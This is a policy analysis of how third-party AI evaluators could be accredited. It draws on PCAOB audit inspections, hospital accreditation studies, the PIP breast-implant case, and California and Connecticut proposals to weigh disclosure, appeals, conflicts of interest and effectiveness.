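ISO/IEC 17011 sets a low minimum for publication. The clause reproduced by OMB.report, a website that collects US government paperwork, requires an accrediting body to publish information about the organisations it has accredited, and the dates and scopes of any suspensions or withdrawals. It doesn't mention refusals, conditions or the reasons for a decision. Clients of an AI evaluator need more than this, although some details should stay private.

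| Item | What to publish | What may need redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | All requirements, grades and worked examples | The contents of prepared test cases; dates of surprise visits |
| Scope | Methods and versions covered, and any related work left out | Very little |
| Interests | Owners, main funders, large clients and free support; reviewers' own ties to AI companies | Relatives' names, exact prices |
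| Reasons | Each major finding and the evidence for it | Trade secrets; security holes that are still open; anything that identifies a whistleblower |
| Conditions | What the evaluator must do, and by when | Details that would help an attacker |
| Refusals | Name, date, scope and main reasons, once any appeal is over | The same as for reasons |
| Complaints | Number, subjects and outcomes | The complainant's identity; accusations that nobody has yet checked |

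Publishing refusals is the most contentious item. A small evaluator might not apply if a published refusal could ruin its reputation. But if refusals stay secret, a rejected evaluator can tell clients that its application is still in progress. An applicant could also avoid publication by withdrawing just before the decision, so the register should record any withdrawal made after the reviewers have reported.

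Redaction is difficult in such a small market. If a register says that an unnamed developer provides 60 per cent of Larkfield's income, most people in the field will guess which one it is. A major client's name is rarely a legitimate secret, since readers need it to judge the evaluator's reports. The accrediting body should make the final decision on each redaction and mark where text has been removed. California's SB 813 already requires IVOs to explain the redactions in their own yearly reports.

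A full report lets outsiders check the reasoning and compare reviewers, but it takes time to redact, and staff may say less in interviews if they know their words will appear online. A summary is quicker to read and safer to release, but its author can leave out awkward findings.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest tiers of disclosure for AI evaluations that would also suit accreditation reviews. The assessed company and the oversight body would get everything, people settling a dispute would get the parts they need, standards bodies would get anonymous statistics, and the public would get a statement with required headings. For an accreditation decision, those headings should include the major findings, the conditions and the share of the evaluator's income that comes from its largest client, so that a summary can't omit them.

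### The audit regulator's 12-month rule

The PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms, delays publishing some of its criticisms. Part I of its reports describes faults in particular audits and is public as soon as the report comes out. Part II describes faults in the firm's *quality control*, the system it uses to manage all its audits, and is private at first.

The firm has 12 months from the report date to fix the faults in Part II. If it satisfies the PCAOB, the law bars the PCAOB from publishing those criticisms. If it doesn't, it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a private review. The PCAOB publishes the criticisms if the firm doesn't ask or the SEC doesn't object, according to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports because the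 firm had not dealt with certain quality control issues in time.

The main argument for the rule is that it rewards firms for fixing problems. A firm that could not avoid publication might spend the year disputing the criticism instead of dealing with it. Firms may also be more open with inspectors if their admissions won't soon become public. Readers can also misunderstand a published criticism. The PCAOB warns in its statement that publication is not a broad judgment on how a firm's system compares with others. CAQ, an audit industry group, reports that 80 per cent of investors agreed that performance figures without context are not enough to judge a firm. Context does matter, although CAQ has an obvious interest in that answer.

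The argument against the rule is that clients keep relying on the firm without knowing about the fault, and may never learn of it. The threat of publication doesn't always work either. Thomson Reuters reported that the PCAOB had criticised Deloitte and Grant Thornton over quality control for the fourth year in a row.

The private period can also last much longer than a year after the inspection, because the year is counted from the date of the report. The PCAOB dated its report on Ernst & Young's 2025 inspection 22 July 2026, so any criticisms in Part II would stay private until at least July 2027. The PCAOB would then need time to judge the firm's fixes, and an SEC review could add more. Late reports have caused trouble before because, as CPA Practice Advisor explained, firms were doing work that the next inspection would cover before the PCAOB had ruled on their fixes from the last one.

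The rule may soon keep more findings private, because criticisms of quality control go into Part II, the private part of the report, and the PCAOB plans to look less at individual audits and more at firms' quality control. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the SEC approved changes to the underlying standard on 2 November 2026. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the shift would conflict with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and weaken protection for investors. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) says the PCAOB has asked for views on how its reports should change.

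A governance review of an AI evaluator would have this problem from the start, because nearly everything it finds is a fault in how the organisation is run. Under the 12-month rule, Larkfield's veto clause and its missing approver would both be private. Larkfield dealt with the missing approver in three months, so the public would never have learned that it had run hacking tests with no one responsible for approving the environment.

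A better rule for AI evaluators would depend on the grade of the finding. The accrediting body would publish major findings with its decision. It would publish minor findings three months later and mark those the evaluator had fixed. If a fault could help an attacker, the body would disclose that it exists but withhold the details until it was fixed. Evaluators could no longer keep a criticism off the record, but an entry showing that they fixed a fault in six weeks, for example, would help them somewhat with clients.

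### Appeals

An evaluator that thinks the reviewers made a wrong decision needs a way to challenge it without going to court. The contents list of ISO/IEC 17011 published by DIN has separate sections for appeals and complaints. An evaluator can appeal a decision about itself, whereas anyone can complain about how an evaluator or the accrediting body has behaved.

Nobody who took part in the first decision should hear the appeal. The appeal panel should consider only the facts as they stood at the time of that decision. Otherwise an evaluator could be refused accreditation, remove a veto clause, and win on appeal instead of applying again, as it should. If the accrediting body has suspended an evaluator because its tests endangered outsiders, the suspension should stay in force until the panel decides.

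The American audit system shows what can go wrong when firms challenge inspection findings in secret. Accounting firms have 30 days to contest a draft inspection report with the PCAOB's board, which can change it. They then have up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), both steps are private, although the PCAOB normally has to publish a redacted report during the SEC's review.

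The latest reports on the four largest firms showed serious faults in 8 per cent of the inspected audits, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. The reports' dates were also unusual, ranging from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas the PCAOB had dated all four the same day in 2025. The blog post suggests that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but it describes this as speculation, and the firms may really have improved. No redacted versions appeared, which counts somewhat against SEC involvement. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, so even a real improvement now looks doubtful. An AI accrediting body could avoid such suspicion by publishing the result of every appeal, with the original finding, the change and the reason.

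Appeals may also make reviewers too lenient, because strict decisions bring them more trouble. An evaluator will appeal a refusal but not an approval that came too easily, and its clients seldom know enough to object. An accrediting body can offset this by having its appeal panel reread a random sample of approvals each year, and by letting whistleblowers and rival evaluators challenge an approval if they have evidence.

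### The accrediting body's own conflicts

Application fees give an accrediting body a reason to approve applicants. Charging the full fee before the review starts, whatever the result, can weaken this incentive, but the body will still want evaluators to return for renewal. A levy on AI developers would remove the dependence on applicants. Developers might object to funding a body that approved harsh evaluators, so a law would have to set the amount and stop them from withholding it.

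Public control can instead make a reviewer dependent on the officials who control its budget and appointments. Compulsory fees fund the PCAOB, yet the CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes how the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The FRONTIER Act bill could leave its licensing office in a weaker position, because the July text lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and authorises no money for the office. An official who can lose the job after one unpopular refusal may refuse few applicants. Fixed terms and a budget set several years ahead would reduce this dependence.

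Accrediting bodies also need people who know the work, and most of those people come from the industry. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026). He surely understands how large audits go wrong. But the blog post raises the question of whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and SEC stayed out of decisions about their old firms, and the public has no way to find out.

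In frontier AI the pool of experts is much smaller. An accrediting body that banned everyone who had worked in the field would have nobody qualified to read the technical files. It could let these people gather evidence and advise, but give most of the votes on the decision panel to people without recent ties to developers or evaluators, such as laboratory assessors, statisticians and retired judges. For each decision, the body should record in its register who recused themselves and why.

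The remaining conflict of interest is the easiest to avoid. An accrediting body should not sell evaluations, because it would be judging its competitors, or sell advice, because it would be assessing its own work. Cyber AB's *ISO IEC 17011* describes accrediting bodies as independent of the organisations they accredit and normally non-profit. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, combines accreditation with testing.

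Training is a harder case. A course on the criteria that is open to everyone at the same price seems harmless and should improve applications, but a private session on how to fix one applicant's contracts is consultancy. An affiliate that sells such sessions would create the same conflict of interest, so the ban on consultancy should cover the accrediting body's whole corporate group.

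## Whether governance reviews improve evaluators' work

Nobody yet knows whether accreditation makes AI evaluators more accurate. No published study appears to compare accredited AI evaluators with unaccredited ones, or to follow the same evaluators before and after a review. The closest evidence comes from financial auditing, hospitals and medical devices.

### Too few accredited evaluators to study

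Accreditation for AI work is too new to have much of a record. In November 2025, BSI became the first certifier that UKAS, Britain's accrediting body, approved to certify AI management systems (BSI, 2025). The approval followed a pilot that UKAS said laid the foundations for a consistent approach. In June 2026, ANAB accredited its first inspection programme for the safety of "physical AI", such as robots (ANAB, 2026). NVIDIA's programme inspects systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's own safety platform.

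Even a good record at these two organisations would be weak evidence about the effect of accreditation. BSI and NVIDIA were large and well funded before they applied, and the first organisations to seek accreditation are probably among the best run.

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality, including whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. An accrediting body could also run an experiment. If 12 evaluators apply and it can review only six this year, it could choose the six by lot, then give all 12 the same recorded test runs with a planted fault.

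With only 12 evaluators and one case each, even a large difference between the reviewed and unreviewed groups could be due to chance. If nine evaluators found the fault, chance alone would put all six reviewed evaluators among them, along with only three of the other six, about 9 per cent of the time. The accrediting body would need to give each evaluator several cases or repeat the exercise the next year.

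Two states may produce some evidence sooner. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut's pilot can select up to five IVOs, and Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. Five evaluators with no comparison group won't provide strong evidence, so Connecticut should at least test them before the pilot starts.

### Inspections of financial auditors

The best evidence comes from the PCAOB's inspections. Many of the accounting firms it oversees are foreign, and some governments barred its inspectors from visiting them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

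The auditors open to inspection did better on three measures than those that were not. They more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also did less *earnings management* (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better). Lamoreaux found no difference between the two groups before inspections began, and the effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

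Both groups of auditors had to register with the PCAOB, so the study in effect compares registration alone with registration plus the prospect of inspection. This is a reason not to expect much from California's AB 1405 registry unless someone also inspects the auditors on it.

The three measures are indirect, though. An auditor who fears an inspector may issue more warnings to be safe, and some of those warnings will be wrong. Countries that kept inspectors out may also have changed in other ways over the same years.

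Inspecting an auditor seems to affect even the audits that inspectors don't review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Their audit quality rose after their auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* starts from the same effect to study the companies themselves, so it isn't separate confirmation.

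If AI evaluators respond in the same way, a review of 10 files could also improve their work outside those files, probably by prompting changes across the whole organisation, such as a new rule on who checks results.

The results are weaker beyond the PCAOB. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen, 2026) used 20 years of data to compare changes in audit quality in countries that set up an oversight board with changes elsewhere. It found "some evidence" of improvement, but the results depended on the measure of quality and the research design. Amsterdam Business School's own summary of the study, *auditing the auditors*, states more confidently that the boards improved audits. It adds that the effect may depend partly on whether a board discloses its findings, how it enforces its rules and what type of oversight it uses.

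Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 audit inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. A large majority believed that auditors often respond to inspections by changing their procedures and quality controls. According to the paper's highlights, these changes ranged from better documentation to the removal of partners. Inspectors thought auditors acted mainly to avoid public criticism and penalties, and some thought auditors cared more about low fees than about quality. Inspectors have a reason to believe that inspections work, but they are also among the few people who see the same firm before and after one.

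All of this evidence concerns inspectors who return regularly and can punish a firm, so it supports surveillance after accreditation much more than it supports a single review beforehand. PCAOB inspectors could also compare each audit with long-established accounting and auditing standards, but most frontier AI tests have no equivalent.

### Hospital accreditation

Hospital studies can measure whether patients survive, which is closer to what people care about. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) studied about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over. It compared 3,337 hospitals that private bodies had accredited with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead.

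| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions passed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest and best-known accreditor, did no better than those accredited by its rivals.

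The comparison hospitals were inspected too, so this result suggests that a prestigious private accreditor may add little to an ordinary public inspection. It does not show that accreditation is useless. The study was also observational, so even the small differences could reflect the kinds of hospital that choose accreditation.

A randomised trial in South Africa comes closer to comparing hospitals with and without an accreditation programme. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*, followed 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, 10 of which entered an accreditation programme. Average compliance with the programme's standards rose from 38 to 76 per cent in those hospitals and stayed at about 37 per cent in the others. But of eight separate indicators of quality, only nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved.

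The trial was small, and care may take longer to improve than compliance. Still, an accrediting body that judged its success by how many requirements applicants met would have concluded that it had done very well.

A third study, *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017), compared death rates among patients admitted during inspections with those among patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. The rate was 7.03 per cent during inspections and 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. The small improvement did not last after the inspectors left. Evaluators may likewise work better during a witnessed evaluation than they do at other times.

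### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. EU law required a notified body to check PIP's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to do this.

According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the evidence of industrial silicone, which French inspectors discovered in 2010.

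The claimant argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to read such records, test devices or make surprise visits, although it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed the required procedure and still missed a fraud that lasted for years.

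From 2013, teams from the European Commission and several countries carried out *joint assessments* of notified bodies, which until then had answered mainly to their own national authority. These assessments are perhaps the nearest precedent for a governance review of AI evaluators. The teams commonly found weaknesses in staff qualifications and in how notified bodies examined manufacturers' clinical evidence. Some notified bodies had to narrow their scope or stop issuing certificates, and the number working on medical devices fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 over about five years.

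The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also changed the rules. It made joint assessments a permanent part of designation, and it requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

The joint assessments found faults that national authorities had missed or tolerated. It is much harder to establish whether patients became safer, because the EU tightened many other rules over the same period. The fall in the number of notified bodies shows that the assessments had consequences, but it does not show that the remaining bodies made better decisions.

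### Whether it matters what reviewers check

The cases form a rough pattern when sorted by what the checker examined.

| Main object of the check | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures, on announced visits | TÜV Rheinland at PIP | Missed the fraud |
| Compliance with a list of standards | South African hospitals | Compliance doubled, but care changed little |
| Completed work | PCAOB inspections | Better audits on several indirect measures |
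| Results measured a second time | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Far fewer false reports |

The evidence is consistent with document checks failing, file checks helping and repeat measurements working best, but it falls well short of proving this. No study here assigned similar organisations to different kinds of check. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors at the same time as it introduced repeat measurements. PIP is famous because the check failed, and there are no comparable court judgments about manufacturers whose paperwork was honest.

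The penalties also differ. An accounting firm that does badly in an inspection can lose a profitable business, whereas the South African hospitals were public and could hardly be closed. Some of the apparent advantage of reading completed files may therefore come from the threat of penalties.

A better argument for the ranking, which doesn't depend on comparing sectors, is that an organization can prepare its documents for a review more easily than it can change its past work. PIP could prepare its documents for an announced visit, but it could not have changed the chemistry of implants that surgeons had already bought. An AI evaluator can write a good policy in a week, but rerunning its test on the same model may contradict a report it published last year. An accrediting body with a limited budget should therefore spend less on reviewing policies and more on checking old files and repeating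 tests. It should also record what each method finds so that it can adjust its spending later.

### Whether accreditation is premature

Business groups opposed California's AB 1405 partly because they thought it came too early. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a hearing. The Chamber and three technology trade groups made the same argument in a letter quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly. They described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures, rules of professional conduct or enough resources for complex audits.

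The groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits and open their records to auditors. The Business Software Alliance, another opponent, preferred impact assessments, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405. A company can usually write these about its own product.

Their description of the field was still largely accurate, and even AI companies told NPR that evaluations can't yet ensure AI systems always behave as intended. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of whole AI systems rather than single models. More than 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and their criteria varied widely. The review concluded that the audits resembled informal evaluations more than formal audits, which need an independent auditor and an agreed standard.

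The Assembly's analysis responded to the objection by arguing that if nobody has decided who may audit, by what standards and with what accountability, the state should do so. The letter itself said that auditors need certification, independence and consequences for misconduct, which is close to a description of accreditation. However, the committee was not neutral, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405.

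In 2026 the Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. That version of the bill would have created a commission to write the missing standards. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not understand every use of AI and that established standards organisations consult thousands of experts over many years. This is a fair criticism of the commission, and the legislature later removed the commission from the bill. But if California waited for the standards organisations to finish, companies would spend those years choosing evaluators with no outside check.

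Companies are already hiring evaluators, so delay would not keep weak audits off the market. The Federation of American Scientists points out that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or assessors the companies chose.

Anthropic's view has also changed. According to the Assembly's analysis, the company argued in 2024 that governments should develop a testing system by trying out prototypes. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators. Anthropic can afford such testing more easily than a smaller rival, so its support for strict rules also serves its commercial interest.

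The objection holds against any accreditation that implies an evaluator can tell whether a frontier model is safe, but it is much weaker against a governance review, which does not depend on settled test methods.

### Whether it protects incumbents

Established firms gain when a licence keeps rivals out, and some are asking for rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House agreement. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance.

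Sullivan has a point, since a firm that reads every test transcript will cost more than one that reads none. But the rules would also exclude a small firm that is cheap because it has low overheads.

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the US market for listed companies after Congress created the PCAOB. Those that left had tended to avoid inspections or receive worse reports than those that stayed, and their former clients received more warnings from their new auditors. Most of the auditors that left therefore seem to have done poor work, at least by measures a regulator would favour.

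The EU made the notified bodies that certify medical devices qualify again under its 2017 regulation, and too few did so in time. In 2023 it postponed the deadline for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because the remaining notified bodies could not handle the work. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators than Europe had notified bodies, so a few slow decisions by an accrediting body could cause a similar shortage.

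Independent critics, many of whom don't want to sell audits, have a different complaint from small firms. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe AI models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. If developers reserved access for accredited evaluators, a critic at a university in Nairobi could lose what little access she has. Developers could also dismiss her findings because she isn't accredited.

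The law can avoid part of this problem. The July 2026 draft of SB 813 defined an AI auditor as someone who conducts a covered audit on behalf of a third party, which would exclude a researcher who tests a public model on her own initiative. Lawmakers should keep that exemption and add legal protection for good-faith research. An accrediting body should also take complaints from these independent researchers, who may be the first to notice that an accredited evaluator's result is wrong.

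### Whether it rewards paperwork

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl accepts that governments can license evaluators but doubts that licences would make evaluators strict. He points out that credit rating agencies were penalised for their bad pre-2008 ratings only years later, and that the penalties never threatened their survival. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of just $745,000. Scholl expects licensed evaluators to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price.

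The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a researcher at the center, told Jefferson Public Radio that compulsory assessments can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and campaigns for licensed IVOs, replies that competing evaluators would improve their methods and that the government could revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no money from corporations, including frontier AI companies. It has no declared financial stake in the evaluators, but it has spent years promoting this model and would find it awkward to conclude that it doesn't work.

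Revocation works as Fathom hopes only if failures are visible. When a restaurant inspector does bad work, diners soon get sick, but an evaluator that misjudges a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe may look reliable for its whole existence. Hidden repeat tests and planted faults are therefore more important in AI than in most fields, because they reveal bad work before anyone gets hurt.

Scholl also argues that assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would remove the competition that Fathom relies on to improve methods. Random assignment and competition may be easier to combine than he suggests. An administrator could assign work at random among evaluators that had passed recent tests, with more going to those that found the most planted faults without raising false alarms. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy instead of for the developer's approval.

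The PIP case and the South African trial both support Scholl's worry about paperwork, and the audit studies give some reason to think that inspectors with real powers can do better. The harm from an accreditation that doesn't ensure good work will also depend on its legal effects. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass verification in Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If the evaluator was careless, a worthless report could strengthen the company's defence against an injured person. States should withhold such legal benefits until accredited evaluators have shown that they find the faults in cases with known answers.
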